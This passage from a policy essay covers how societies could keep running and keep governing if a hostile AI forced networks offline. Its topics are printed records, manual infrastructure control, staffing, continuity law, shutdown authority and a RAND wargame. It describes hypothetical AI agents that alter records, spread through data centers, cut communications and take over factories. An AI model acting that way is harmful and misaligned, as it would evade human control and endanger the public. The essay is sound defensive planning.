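Network maps and engineering drawings should come first, because repair crews need them to restore everything else. They take up little space but would be very useful to a saboteur, so they should be kept in a locked cabinet. Payroll records can be crude, since an employer could repeat last month's payment and correct it later. The land register can wait longest because few people need to sell a house during a blackout, although an AI that altered the register could cause disputes for years. Copies of state registers kept abroad would survive a disaster at home, but a town still needs records it can reach without a network.

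A population register can also be dangerous. The Dutch register was so thorough that it helped the German occupiers find Jews, and in March 1943 members of the resistance set fire to Amsterdam's records. If an AI captured a state, as in case (c), it could misuse a register in the same way. Printed lists for rationing need only addresses, the number of people in each household and any urgent medical needs.

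### Printing patient summaries for one hospital

Ireland's figures give a rough idea of the work of printing patient summaries at a single hospital. If the country's 54 acute hospitals divided the population equally, each would serve about 93,000 people and see about 260 outpatients a day. Suppose one of them also has 400 inpatients. Each summary fills both sides of one sheet and lists the patient's conditions, medicines, allergies, recent test results and next of kin. The printer produces 50 sides a minute.

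| Patients | Sheets | Printing time | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current inpatients | 400 | 16 minutes | Every day |
| Outpatients due in the next four weeks | 5,200 | 3.5 hours | Every week |
| Everyone the hospital serves | 93,000 | 62 hours | Once, then replace changed sheets |

The first two sets come to 8,000 sheets a week. At 3 cents a side, they would cost about $480 a week, or $25,000 a year, and one clerk could handle them part-time.

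The full set would cost about $5,600 to print and weigh 465 kg. Keeping it up to date is the larger job. If 2% of the summaries change each week and a clerk takes one minute to replace each sheet, the work takes

93,000 × 0.02 × 1 minute = 31 hours a week

For a country of 100 million people, the full set would need 500 tonnes of paper, about $6 million for printing and nearly 1,000 clerks. That is affordable, but the two smaller sets would provide much of the benefit for far less work. The smaller sets wouldn't help with emergency patients who had no appointment, but hospitals could give people with serious conditions a copy of their own summary to carry, and then wouldn't need to file it.

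Hospitals have to do all this printing before the emergency, while the record system still works. They also need blank forms, and occasional practice days so that younger staff learn to use the forms.

Typing everything back in would take longer than printing it. During a four-week outage at normal activity, this hospital would have 5,200 outpatient visits and 11,200 inpatient days. If each visit and each inpatient day produced one sheet that took ten minutes to enter, five clerks would need more than 15 weeks to do the roughly 2,700 hours of work.

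The old printouts would also help staff find records that an AI had changed. They could compare a random sample of the restored computer records with the paper, much as officials audit an election. If the AI had altered a fraction *f* of the records, the chance that a sample of *n* would include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If the AI had altered 1% of the records, comparing 299 randomly chosen records with their paper copies would give a 95% chance of finding at least one altered record. If it had altered only ten of the 93,000, the chance would be about 3%. Doctors would therefore need to check each patient's drug doses and allergies against the paper before relying on the computer again. A printout copies whatever the computer held that day, including any altered records, so clerks should lock away several months of dated printouts before shredding any. They could then call the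 doctor about any dose that changed between printouts without a doctor's note.

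## Running essential services by hand

Manual operation means running a service with people and simple controls instead of software. It requires equipment that people can still work by hand, since a printed drawing that shows a repair crew where a valve is helps only if the valve has a wheel they can turn. With manual operation, defenders could cut networks and switch off suspect computers without losing water, power and hospital care altogether.

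Almost all services run by hand would still use some automation. Fuses, float valves and simple thermostats act on their own, but they contain no program for an intruder to alter. Manual operation usually combines devices like these with people who start, stop and adjust the larger machines.

### Which controls people can still work

| Place | What software controls now | What people can do by hand | What usually has no manual control |
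|---|---|---|---|
| Substation | Remote switching, voltage, disconnection of faulty lines | Open and close switches on site, read meters | Disconnecting a faulty line fast enough |
| Waterworks | Pumps, chemical doses, filter cleaning | Turn valves, start pumps at a local panel, test the water | Pumps and filters that run only through electronic controllers |
| Railway | Signals, track switches, distances between trains | Crank the track switches, pass trains by telephone, guard crossings | Driverless trains, and the motors of modern locomotives |
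| Hospital ward | Drip rates, alarms, drug warnings, test results | Count drops, take pulses, measure blood pressure | Scanners, dialysis machines, most laboratory analysers |

A substation changes the voltage of electricity and sends it on to local lines. If a tree falls on one of those lines, a protective relay has to open a circuit breaker, a large switch, within about a tenth of a second. Nobody can react that fast, so this job has to stay automatic, but older relays do it with coils and springs instead of software. Closing the breaker again is less urgent, and people can do it on site after checking the line.

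Waterworks give people more time because tanks store water. If a town's tanks hold half a day's supply, an operator can check the level every hour and start a pump when it gets low.

Trains can run without computers too, but far fewer of them. Two signallers can let one train at a time into the stretch of track between them and confirm by telephone when it has left. The number of trains an hour in each direction is then

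60 / (60L / v + c)

where *L* is the length of the stretch in kilometres, *v* is the speed in kilometres per hour and *c* is the number of minutes the signallers need between trains. For 10 km at 60 km/h with five minutes between trains, that gives four trains an hour. A main line with modern signals can often carry 12 or more, so food and fuel would have to take priority over commuters.

On a hospital ward, a nurse can replace an electronic infusion pump with a bag on a pole and a clamp on the tube. The right setting is

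drops per minute = millilitres × drops per millilitre / minutes

To give a litre of fluid over eight hours through a drip that delivers 20 drops per millilitre, a nurse has to set it to 1,000 × 20 / 480 ≈ 42 drops a minute, counting them against a watch. If each check takes two minutes and 20 patients need one every hour, checking the drips takes 40 minutes of each hour. Replacing a ventilator takes much more labour, because somebody has to squeeze a bag by hand every five or six seconds for as long as the patient can't breathe unaided.

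### Restoring power in Ukraine

On December 23, 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers by opening circuit breakers at three distribution companies. CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), from a US program on the security of industrial equipment, counts more than 50 affected substations, while eWeek's *Hackers Infiltrated Ukrainian Power Grid Months Before Cyber Attack* gives 27, a figure from an early industry investigation. The number of companies also took time to establish. SANS and E-ISAC, which analysed the attack for the industry, note that one company's first update mentioned only about 80,000 customers.

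After the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, crews restored power within one to six hours by closing breakers by hand, but the power companies needed months to fully restore their computer systems, according to OT Security Notes' *Ukraine Power Grid* (2026). CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* adds that staff had to switch the dispatch centre to manual mode. NDTV's *US Sophisticated Attackers Hacked Ukrainian Electric Grid* reports that the affected sites were still running under "constrained operations" more than two months later. Presumably dispatchers couldn't rely on remote control and had to keep people available to switch equipment on site.

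A second cyberattack cut power to part of Kyiv in December 2016, and engineers again restored it by hand, this time in just over an hour.

These cases are strong evidence that people can restart a local grid without trusted computers. But conditions were fairly favourable, because the breakers still worked, the crews had fuel and phones, and most of Ukraine's grid was unaffected. An AI that kept attacking could force crews to stay at the substations for weeks. Manual skills also mattered, and Ukraine relied on manual equipment more than most American utilities did, as the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019) notes.

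### Making aluminium without computers

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with 35,000 employees in 40 countries, suffered a ransomware attack on March 19, 2019. Its European production of billets, which are solid logs of metal, switched to manual operation and was largely unaffected, according to Argus' *Hydro extruding still hobbled by cyber attacks* (2019). But its extrusion plants, which press billets into products such as window frames and car parts, were at about half capacity two days after the attack.

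The difference probably arose because workers who cast the same billets every day can carry on from memory, while workers at an extrusion plant have to know which of thousands of shapes each customer wants. Retired workers returned to some plants because they remembered how to run them on paper.

The extrusion business later reached an average of 85% of normal output, but it still relied on many workarounds that differed from plant to plant (Argus, *Outage at Hydro Norwegian aluminium plant*, 2019). By April 12 most of the company's operations were back at or near normal levels, but this took "a lot of extra efforts" from staff, according to Hydro's *Update on cyber attack April 12*. Billing and financial reporting were still behind.

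Hydro first estimated the attack's cost for the quarter at NOK 400–450 million, then lowered the estimate to NOK 300–350 million, or about $35–41 million, in *First quarter 2019* (2019). The attack began with only 13 days left in the quarter, so it cost roughly $3 million a day. Extrusion sales fell to 333,000 tonnes from 362,000 a year earlier, but ProgramBusiness' *Norsk Hydro Sees 52 Million Hit Cyberattack* notes that the company had planned for part of that fall before the attack.

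### Cases from 2025

Working by hand had equally mixed results in 2025. When a cyberattack disabled shared check-in software at several European airports in September, Brussels Airport checked passengers in by hand and still had to cancel about half of one day's departures. The Japanese brewer Asahi took orders by phone, fax and pen after an attack later that month. Its October beer sales were roughly 90% of the previous year's, but its soft drink sales were only about 60%. Jaguar Land Rover had no workable manual substitute and stopped making cars for about five weeks.

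In December 2025, an attack on Poland's energy system cut communications with at least 30 wind and solar farms. They kept generating because the equipment on site could run without outside instructions. If local controls are sound, a site may need people only to change how it runs, although the grid operator can't reduce its output remotely while communications are down.

### The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act

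Ukraine's recovery encouraged some American senators to look for simpler controls. Angus King of Maine and James Risch of Idaho first proposed the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in 2016, and Congress passed it in December 2019 as part of the annual defence bill. The idea was that an attacker would have to physically touch the equipment. *King Legislation Protecting Energy Grid from Cyberattacks* (2019), from Senator King's office, describes the approach as using "retro" technology to isolate the grid's most important controls.

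The act set up a two-year pilot program at the national laboratories that companies could choose to join, and a working group to write a national engineering strategy. It didn't order any utility to install a manual switch. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2018) contains an earlier version of the text, in which the laboratories would evaluate analog and nondigital controls, controls built for a single purpose, and physical controls as forms of protection. The committee's 2019 version authorized $11.5 million. By comparison, the Department of Energy told the committee in 2017 that it had invested more than $210 million in cybersecurity research for energy systems since 2010.

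Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI-ETF)* lists the main results:

- a searchable table of more than 75 security standards for industrial controls;
- a model layout for the control systems of electricity companies, with versions for substations, power stations, small local generators and control centers;
- 20 categories of weakness in industrial controls, including some that come from design and human factors;
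- a national strategy for "cyber-informed engineering", published in June 2022.

The International Society of Automation, which writes industrial standards, is adapting the model layouts. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, has considered adding the categories to its public list of weaknesses.

But none of the four products tests how well people can run a modern grid with manual controls or estimates what those controls would cost. In December 2025 the Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* still described the program's final report as "coming soon". The program has therefore done more to improve the design of digital systems than to show how many of them a utility could do without.

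### Engineering out the worst consequences

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, also developed a method called consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering. It assumes that a skilled and determined attacker will get into the network. That makes it a good fit for a hostile AI, whose skill nobody can estimate in advance. Industrial Cyber's *CIE and CCE methodologies can deliver engineered industrial systems* names its four phases, which work roughly as follows:

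1. **Consequence prioritization.** Managers choose the few events that would do the most serious damage.
2. **System-of-systems analysis.** Engineers trace the equipment, information and suppliers involved in those events.
3. **Consequence-based targeting.** They work out how an attacker could cause each one.
4. **Mitigations and protections.** They change the system so that the event can't happen, or so that people can stop it in time.

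Suppose the managers of a waterworks worry that software could put too much chlorine in the water. A town of 100,000 on its minimum supply needs about 3 kilograms a day, or 2 milligrams per litre. If the plant fits a pump that can't deliver more than 6 kilograms a day, the highest possible dose is 4 milligrams per litre, which is the American limit for drinking water. An intruder could still command a larger dose, but the pump couldn't supply it. (This works only while the water is flowing normally, so the pump also needs a mechanical cutoff for low flow.)

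The method is most convincing for dangers that a simple physical limit can prevent. It is less convincing for train collisions, because an undersized part cannot keep two trains apart. The method also takes skilled engineers a long time, so a country would have to use it on its most dangerous sites first.

### Lost skills and missing staff

People lose skills that they stop using. Doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced an AI assistant. In the months afterwards, the rate fell to 22% in colonoscopies they did without it. The researchers, who published in 2025, couldn't rule out other causes, such as a heavier workload. But if the doctors did lose skill, it took only a few months, and most control-room staff have relied on software for much longer.

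Automation also removes the posts people would go back to. Britain's railway has been moving the work of about 800 signal boxes into about a dozen control centres. Many of the old boxes have closed, and there would be too few signallers to pass trains by telephone even if they all remembered how.

The speed at which failures spread is harder to fix than a shortage of staff. The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "tight coupling", in which a failure in one part of a system spreads before anyone has time to respond. More operators wouldn't help much with that, but larger tanks, lower speeds and longer gaps between trains would give the existing operators time to act.

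Some equipment should stay off if its automatic protection has failed. A gas boiler, for example, needs a device that cuts the fuel as soon as its flame goes out, and a person watching through a window isn't a safe replacement. Manual procedures should list the machines that nobody may run by hand, since tired crews under pressure might try to run them.

### Dependence on AI services

AI could make all this harder by taking over jobs that people still do. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI, in which almost a quarter said they used AI agents at least moderately. Only one in five had a mature system for governing them. He recommends that infrastructure operators keep a way to run without AI, including manual modes, and accepts that maintaining this alongside the automated system would cost money.

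ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports on a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks. The survey found that 79% of their organisations had no tested way to shut down an AI agent in real time, more than the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. Kiteworks sells security products, so it benefits from alarming results. The figure also covers only the ability to stop an agent, and an organisation that can do so may still have nobody to take over the agent's work.

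It is much less clear how many organisations have such people. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 wasn't much of a test, because its customers could switch to other models. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that losing a model could disrupt work overnight, and recommended having alternatives to any single provider. Alternatives would help in an ordinary outage, but not if defenders had closed the data centers or no longer trusted any AI system.

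Switching off its AI tools for a day can show an organisation which jobs depend on them, and it costs less than a survey. The organisation should then keep at least a few people doing those jobs by hand.

### How many people one utility would need

Consider an electricity distributor with 100 substations. At the Ukrainian ratio of about 50 substations to 225,000 customers, it would serve 450,000 customers, or roughly a million people. The estimate assumes that:

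- remote control has failed everywhere, but the switches on site work;
- for safety, crews always work in pairs;
- 20 substations are important enough to need a crew at all times;
- travelling crews look after the other 80, and need 45 minutes for each visit, including the drive;
- those crews must be able to visit every substation within six hours, the longest outage in Ukraine;
- each post takes five people to staff around the clock.

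For *n* substations, *t* hours per visit and a limit of *T* hours, the number of travelling crews is

n × t / T = 80 × 0.75 / 6 = 10

| Work | Posts | People |
|---|---|---|
| Crews at 20 important substations | 40 | 200 |
| Ten travelling crews | 20 | 100 |
| Control room with paper diagrams and radios | 8 | 40 |
| Replacements for the sick and exhausted (20%) | – | 68 |
| **Total** | **68** | **408** |

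If the company already employs 150 people qualified for this work, it needs 258 reserve operators. They could be retired staff, electricians from other companies, or employees who normally do other jobs. Four days of practice a year, at $400 per person per day, would cost about $410,000 a year, or a little less than $1 per customer. The initial training would cost more.

The result depends heavily on the travel time and on how many substations need permanent crews. If snow doubled the time for each visit to 90 minutes, the company would need 20 travelling crews and another 120 people, including replacements. Putting a permanent crew at each of the 100 substations would take 1,000 people, not counting the control room. The estimate also leaves out anyone who repairs damage.

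A country of 100 million would have about a hundred utilities of this size. Together they would need roughly 41,000 people, about 26,000 of them reserves. Waterworks, railways and hospitals would need their own people as well.

### What to make and whom to train

Manual switches and valve wheels are useful only if they bypass the computer. The switch should physically disconnect the computer from the motor, so that no command can override the person operating it. A "manual" button on a touchscreen doesn't do this, because it only sends a request to the software. Factories could make simple switches and hand cranks within weeks or months, but installing them takes skilled workers and often a planned outage, so utilities would do well to add them whenever they replace old equipment.

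Analogue gauges come next because they are cheap and operators need accurate readings. Unlike the screens at Natanz, a pressure gauge connected directly to a pipe can't show a reading that software has faked. At an assumed $100 each, 200 gauges for a waterworks would cost $20,000 before installation.

Every site also needs a printed procedure that a reserve operator can follow, with photographs, steps in the right order and clear warnings about when to stop. Equipment labels that match the procedure are just as important. The people who know the old methods should write these procedures before they retire.

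Spare parts should include motors, fuses, cranks and relays that work without software. Hospitals need drip sets with clamps, blood pressure cuffs and hand-squeezed breathing bags. A hospital with 400 inpatients, half of them on drips, would use about 1,600 drip sets in a month if nurses changed each set every four days. At $2 each, the sets would cost $3,200.

Training has to start first because it takes the longest and factories can't speed it up. The US Naval Academy began teaching navigation by the stars again in 2015, partly because of worries about attacks on satellite navigation. Utilities could similarly practice manual operation on a regular day, one site at a time, while the automatic controls can still take over if something goes wrong.

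Manual controls would be most useful in case (b), because an AI without robots can't touch them. In case (c), a person helping the AI could turn a valve by hand, so important sites would need locks, guards and a two-person rule for dangerous changes.

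## Governing after infrastructure is lost

Continuity of government means the arrangements that keep lawful authority working after a country loses its leaders, buildings or communications. Crews who run a power grid by hand still need someone with that authority to decide which areas get electricity. People handing out food and technicians waiting for an order to switch off a data center also need someone with lawful authority to direct them.

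### What a continuity plan contains

The United States publishes a good deal about its planning. FEMA's *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024) sets minimum requirements for federal departments, which have five main parts:

- **Essential functions.** Each department lists the work it can't postpone, such as defending the country or paying benefits.
- **Succession.** For each leading post, a written list names at least three positions whose holders could take over. The largest departments should include somebody who works far from headquarters.
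- **Delegated authority.** A document tells successors what they may decide, what starts and ends their authority, and whether they can pass it on.
- **Alternate sites.** Staff move to another building and resume essential work within 12 hours, with arrangements to continue for at least 30 days. If they can't move, they hand the work to a trained team elsewhere, which FEMA calls devolution.
- **Reconstitution.** A separate manager and team, chosen beforehand, organise the return to normal work.

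A leader can start the plan by ordering it, which FEMA calls an active trigger. A passive trigger applies when nobody can reach the leaders. Staff then start the plan without an order once they see that conditions written down in advance have been met. Passive triggers would matter a great deal against an AI that could cut leaders off or imitate them.

The directive suits storms and bombs better than a hostile AI. It treats working from home as a way to keep operating, and it requires staff lists to include email addresses and government mobile numbers. Its example communications plan starts with the telephone network and the internet, then mobile and satellite phones, with radio as the last resort.

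The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) moves responsibility for emergencies towards the states, asks them to build reliable stockpiles, and calls for spreading command across the country's regions. That should help, since a region used to managing alone needs fewer messages from Washington. But the strategy also tells planners to avoid "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios", and many planners would probably consider a hostile AI one of these.

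### Britain's regional commissioners

In 1939 Britain appointed a commissioner for each civil defence region to take over the government's full powers there if the region lost contact with London. None had to, because every region stayed in contact with London throughout the war.

The government revived the idea when planning for nuclear war. By the early 1960s it planned to put a minister in charge of each region, in a protected headquarters with civil servants, police and military officers. They would ration food, direct labour and keep order until a national government could form again. About 4,000 people were to run what remained of central government from a bunker at Corsham in Wiltshire.

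This arrangement would work without a capital or a national network, which makes it attractive against an AI. It would also give one minister enormous power with no parliament to supervise its use. In 1963 peace campaigners found a regional headquarters near Reading and published its location. In 1982 the government called off Hard Rock, a national civil defence exercise, after many local councils refused to take part. The councils were protesting against nuclear weapons and might have cooperated in a real emergency, but the plan relied on their staff and vehicles and could easily have failed without them.

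### Would the American plans have worked?

In *Raven Rock* (2017), a history of the US government's plans to survive a nuclear war, the journalist and historian Garrett Graff is sceptical of those plans. Chief Justice Earl Warren turned down his place in a bunker because there was none for his wife. In 1977 the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, ordered a surprise drill to fly the president out of Washington. The helicopter came late, and the Secret Service nearly fired on it.

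The government used its plans during a real attack on September 11, 2001. President Bush had trouble communicating from his aircraft. The Speaker of the House went to a bunker, but Senator Robert Byrd, next in the line of succession, went home. Gruetzemacher cites Graff's book as a reason to doubt that government plans would work in a nationwide crisis.

Graff's cases are good evidence that evacuation plans break down because of family ties and faulty equipment, but weaker evidence about a shutdown meant to contain an AI, which would leave offices standing and might allow days to prepare. In that case, written authority for officials already in place would matter more than bunkers. Warren's objection would still apply, because people will be reluctant to staff a post for 30 days if they don't know that their families have food and heat.

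### Estonia's registers in Luxembourg

Estonia's government does most of its business online and the country borders Russia, so the government worries about losing both its computers and its territory. It keeps copies of ten important databases in a data center in Luxembourg, under an agreement the two countries signed in 2017. These include the treasury's payment system and the registers of pensions, businesses, population, land and identity documents, according to OpenGov Asia's *Estonian government approves agreement with Luxembourg* (2017).

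Estonia keeps copies of government data at a site in Luxembourg that it calls a data embassy. According to ERR News' *Estonian government approves setting up data embassy in Luxembourg*, the plan required immunity for both the data and the servers, much like that of an ordinary embassy. e-Estonia's *Data Embassy* adds that the site can also run the most critical services. If an invader occupied Tallinn, a government in exile could still prove who owned a house and who was a citizen. Monaco has since set up a similar site, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

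### How Ukraine has kept governing

Ukraine had to do something similar quickly. A week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, parliament voted to let public bodies store data in foreign clouds. Amazon then helped carry copies of the data out of the country on suitcase-sized storage devices. Microsoft later reported that an early Russian missile hit a government data center, but by then many services could run from elsewhere.

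Ukraine's parliament approved martial law on the day of the invasion and continued to meet in Kyiv, often without announcing when. The president also stayed in Kyiv and appointed military administrations to run the regions. Russian forces abducted several mayors, including the mayor of Melitopol, so deputies had to take over. These abductions support FEMA's rule that each post should have several possible successors.

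Ukraine's experience is strong evidence that a government can survive invasion, missile strikes and repeated blackouts. But Ukraine had foreign allies whose networks were safe, and most of its own networks kept working.

### Why copies abroad may not be enough

e-Estonia (2020) presents the data embassy as a way to keep a state functioning normally after a cyberattack, a war or a natural disaster. The claim is convincing for war and natural disasters, because neither is likely to strike Tallinn and Luxembourg at once. It is less convincing for a cyberattack, since the two sites exchange data over a network and an intruder with an administrator's password might be able to reach both.

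In December 2024 hackers disabled Ukraine's registers of births, marriages, property and companies. A pro-Russian group claimed that it had also deleted backup copies in Poland. The claim may be false. The government restored the registers after about a month, so at least some copies had survived.

If a hostile AI altered a land record through an official's account, the next update would copy the false record to Estonia's backup in Luxembourg. If defenders shut down international networks, officials in Tallinn couldn't reach the backup. And if the AI had spread to data centers in Luxembourg, defenders might have to switch off the one that held Estonia's records.

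States should therefore keep their copies abroad and have couriers add dated copies on tape. Embassies would be sensible places to store them.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, participants didn't know who was attacking them, and good records wouldn't have settled the argument. Smith and colleagues ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each group had 11 to 14 members, for a total of 50 places. Current or former US officials filled 17 of these, seven of them as senior leaders, and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the rest.

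In the first part, a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Participants had to advise the president without knowing who was responsible, and their answers depended heavily on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | What participants wanted to do |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan |
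| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Work with China immediately to lock down networks |

These responses are incompatible, since the United States could hardly send forces towards Taiwan while asking China to help search its networks. Participants also worried about further attacks and said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive measures.

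They did find steps that made sense regardless of who was responsible. These included protecting military communications and critical infrastructure, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots. But they didn't know which systems were most at risk or whether a coordinated shutdown was even possible. To list the infrastructure to unplug, they had to start from the government's general list of critical sectors.

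The second part took place a week later. Participants learned that AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories. The participants now wanted to strike back, and their ideas ranged from isolating one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would destroy equipment that the response needed.

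The exercise is useful evidence of how officials might reason, but not of which response would work. Only the last group consisted entirely of current or former officials, and the organisers chose many participants for their interest in AI. The organisers also revealed the culprit after a week. Real defenders might take longer to identify the attacker, since OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face break-in to connect it to its own agents.

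### Who may cut power to a region

Suppose an AI has spread through data centers in an American region of five million people. Disconnecting individual sites has failed, and the president's advisers propose cutting power to the whole region.

Two existing powers come close to allowing this. Under the first, the president tells the energy secretary in writing that a "grid security emergency" exists (Code of Federal Regulations). The secretary can then give orders to any owner, user or operator of critical electric infrastructure (Code of Federal Regulations, *Applicability of emergency orders*). A departmental council normally meets first, but the secretary can choose a faster procedure (Code of Federal Regulations, *Issuing an emergency order*).

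However, according to the Department of Energy, the law limits such orders to measures that "protect or restore the reliability" of critical electric infrastructure. If the AI were attacking the grid, the secretary could argue that cutting off one region protected the others. That argument would be much harder if the AI were only using electricity like any other customer.

The other power is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* describes it as broad enough to require almost any temporary change to the electricity system. But the section's wording concerns the generation and delivery of electricity, and the government has recently used it to keep power stations running. For example, the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Amid Winter Storm Fern* reports that the government let plants in the region exceed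 limits in state law and environmental permits during the storm.

A utility ordered to cut power to five million people might ask a court whether the order was legal, and the delay could be harmful. The AI shutdown bills before Congress wouldn't resolve the legal question, because they concern AI developers and their models. Congress would need to specify in advance who can order a regional power cut, for what purpose and for how long.

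### How much evidence to require

Gruetzemacher wants the most severe shutdowns to have approval from the highest political level and extremely reliable confirmation of the threat. He admits that such confirmation may not come quickly. The amount of evidence leaders need also depends on what the shutdown would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *D* the number of people it would kill, *e* the chance that the shutdown would prevent those deaths, and *C* the number of people the shutdown itself would kill. Counting only deaths, the shutdown is worthwhile if

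p > C / (e × D)

The blackout in Spain was followed by about 167 extra deaths, or roughly 17 for every five million people. At the 0.09% rate of extra deaths from Puerto Rico's much longer blackout, a population of five million would have 4,500. Suppose the AI would otherwise kill 10,000 people. A one-day power cut might have a 5% chance of stopping it, because most data centers would still be running on generators, while a cut lasting months might have a 50% chance.

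| Length of the cut | Deaths it causes | Chance it stops the AI | Probability needed that the threat is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 17 | 5% | 3.4% |
| Several months | 4,500 | 50% | 90% |

Leaders could reasonably order a brief cut on suspicion, but would need to be nearly certain before letting it continue for months. If the AI threatened a million people, the probability needed to justify the long cut would fall to 0.9%. The estimates of *e* and *D* are guesses, and advisers who favoured a shutdown could easily choose numbers to justify it, so someone outside the group proposing the shutdown should check them.

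### If local officials lose contact

The region could lose contact with Washington before an order arrives. Gruetzemacher suggests that some protocols may need to make a shutdown the default if nobody can reach the people in charge.

Nuclear planners have faced the same problem. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower gave certain commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack left them unable to reach him. British prime ministers write letters to the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines, who open them only if they conclude that the government has been destroyed. Commanders reportedly check several signs first, including whether BBC radio is still broadcasting.

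An AI might cut communications on purpose to provoke local officials into ordering a blackout, so losing contact alone shouldn't be enough to authorize one. Officials should first have to try radio and send a courier, and somebody they trust should have seen evidence of the AI's activity in person. Two officials from different organisations, such as the governor's office and the grid operator, should both have to agree. Their authority could last one day at first and be extended only if they still couldn't reach anyone and had found stronger evidence.

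If a message does get through, officials need an authenticator to tell a real order from a fake one. They should also know what to do with a real order that contradicts what they can see. The simplest rule is to obey any real order to stop the shutdown unless they have reason to think somebody gave it under duress.

### Delegating early or waiting

Giving more people the power to order a shutdown makes it more likely that somebody can act in time, but also that somebody will act wrongly. Consider ten regions whose officials can each order a one-day power cut. If each has a 1% chance a year of doing so by mistake or for bad reasons, and each cut kills 17 people, the expected cost is

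10 × 0.01 × 17 = 1.7 deaths a year

Suppose there is a 1% chance a year of a real attack on one of the regions, and a 30% chance that it would lose contact with the capital. With the earlier figures, local authority would then save

0.01 × 0.3 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 1.5 lives a year

So unrestricted delegation does slightly more harm than good in this example. If officials could act only after losing contact, false orders might become ten times rarer and cause 0.17 deaths a year, while the benefit would stay the same. The inputs are invented, and a tenfold higher chance of attack would justify even unrestricted delegation. But the restriction improves the result whatever the chance of attack, as long as it doesn't slow officials down too much.

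False alarms happen. In January 2018 a state employee in Hawaii warned the whole population of an incoming missile, and the correction came 38 minutes later.

Abuse of a shutdown power is harder to quantify. In May 2025 the Department of Energy used its emergency power to stop a Michigan utility from closing the J.H. Campbell coal plant. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) notes that state and federal regulators had already found the plant unnecessary for reliable supply. By late July the energy secretary had signed five emergency orders that year, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Issues Emergency Order to Safeguard Mid-Atlantic Power Grid* (2025). The administration says it is protecting the public from power shortages, but the Campbell case suggests that a president could stretch a loosely worded shutdown power well beyond its purpose.

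Waiting for Washington is also risky, because an official who waits too long may have no working equipment left to shut down. Delegation makes most sense for measures that do little harm and are easy to reverse, such as disconnecting one data center. A regional power cut should require approval from a higher authority whenever one is available.

### Who may end the shutdown

Emergency orders under the grid security law expire after 15 days unless the government renews them. Such limits protect well against abuse, but they conflict with Gruetzemacher's rule that containment should last until somebody has verified that the threat is gone. If an order expired before then, utilities might reconnect machines that still held copies of the AI. But the government might never be able to prove that no copies remained, so an order that required this proof could last indefinitely.

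One solution is to set a legal deadline for reviewing the shutdown without having power return automatically when the deadline passes. Every 15 days, people who did not order the shutdown would have to vote on whether to continue it. Congress could hold the vote if it were able to meet; otherwise, the region's state legislators could. If they voted to end the shutdown, engineers would restore power in stages, starting with hospitals and homes and leaving suspect data centers disconnected. The official who gave the original order could end it sooner but could not extend it alone.

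Ukraine shows both the value and the limits of such votes. Parliament has repeatedly renewed martial law, usually for 90 days at a time, so the president has had to keep asking for its consent. But the country can't hold national elections under martial law, so the same members keep voting. Gruetzemacher argues that a recovery that restored infrastructure but concentrated power would be inadequate. A continuity plan should therefore include a way to hold paper-based elections.

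### Directing factories and sharing out food

During a long shutdown the government would also have to decide what factories made and who received the goods. The main American law for this, the Defense Production Act of 1950, lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders, allocate scarce materials, and pay for new production. The government used it in 2020 to get ventilators from General Motors. The National Resilience Strategy calls for industry that can raise production quickly, but gives no quantities.

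These powers work best when officials already know what to order. A prepared contract might specify which model a pump manufacturer should build, how many, and where to send them if the phones fail. Local officials also need permission to buy fuel and food on credit, since they may be unable to reach the treasury.

Rationing takes many people. In the Second World War, the United States ran it through more than 5,000 local boards, staffed largely by volunteers. Britain issued ration books and made each household register with particular shops, so the shops knew how much demand to expect and forged books were harder to use.

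The same system could work in a town of 100,000 with 40,000 households and ten emergency food shops. Each shop would serve 4,000 households a week. If it opened for 60 hours a week, it would have to serve about 67 households an hour. With four counters, each household would get about three and a half minutes. A country of 100 million would need 40 million ration cards. At 10 cents each, they would cost $4 million to print, and depots could store them for years.

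Emergency measures can last much longer than the emergency. Britain kept rationing until 1954, nine years after the war, and kept the identity cards it introduced in 1939 until 1952. The country still had real shortages after the war, but a law that set an end date for each emergency power would have forced the government to justify keeping it.

### Telling other governments

A country that suddenly switched off its networks and power could alarm its rivals, who might think it was preparing for war or had just been attacked. Searching for the AI in another country's data centers would look even more threatening. In all four runs of RAND's exercise, participants wanted a private channel to China, set up well before any crisis so that both sides would already be familiar with the danger. They also wanted ways to deter other countries from exploiting the crisis, although putting forces on alert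 could make reassurances harder to believe.

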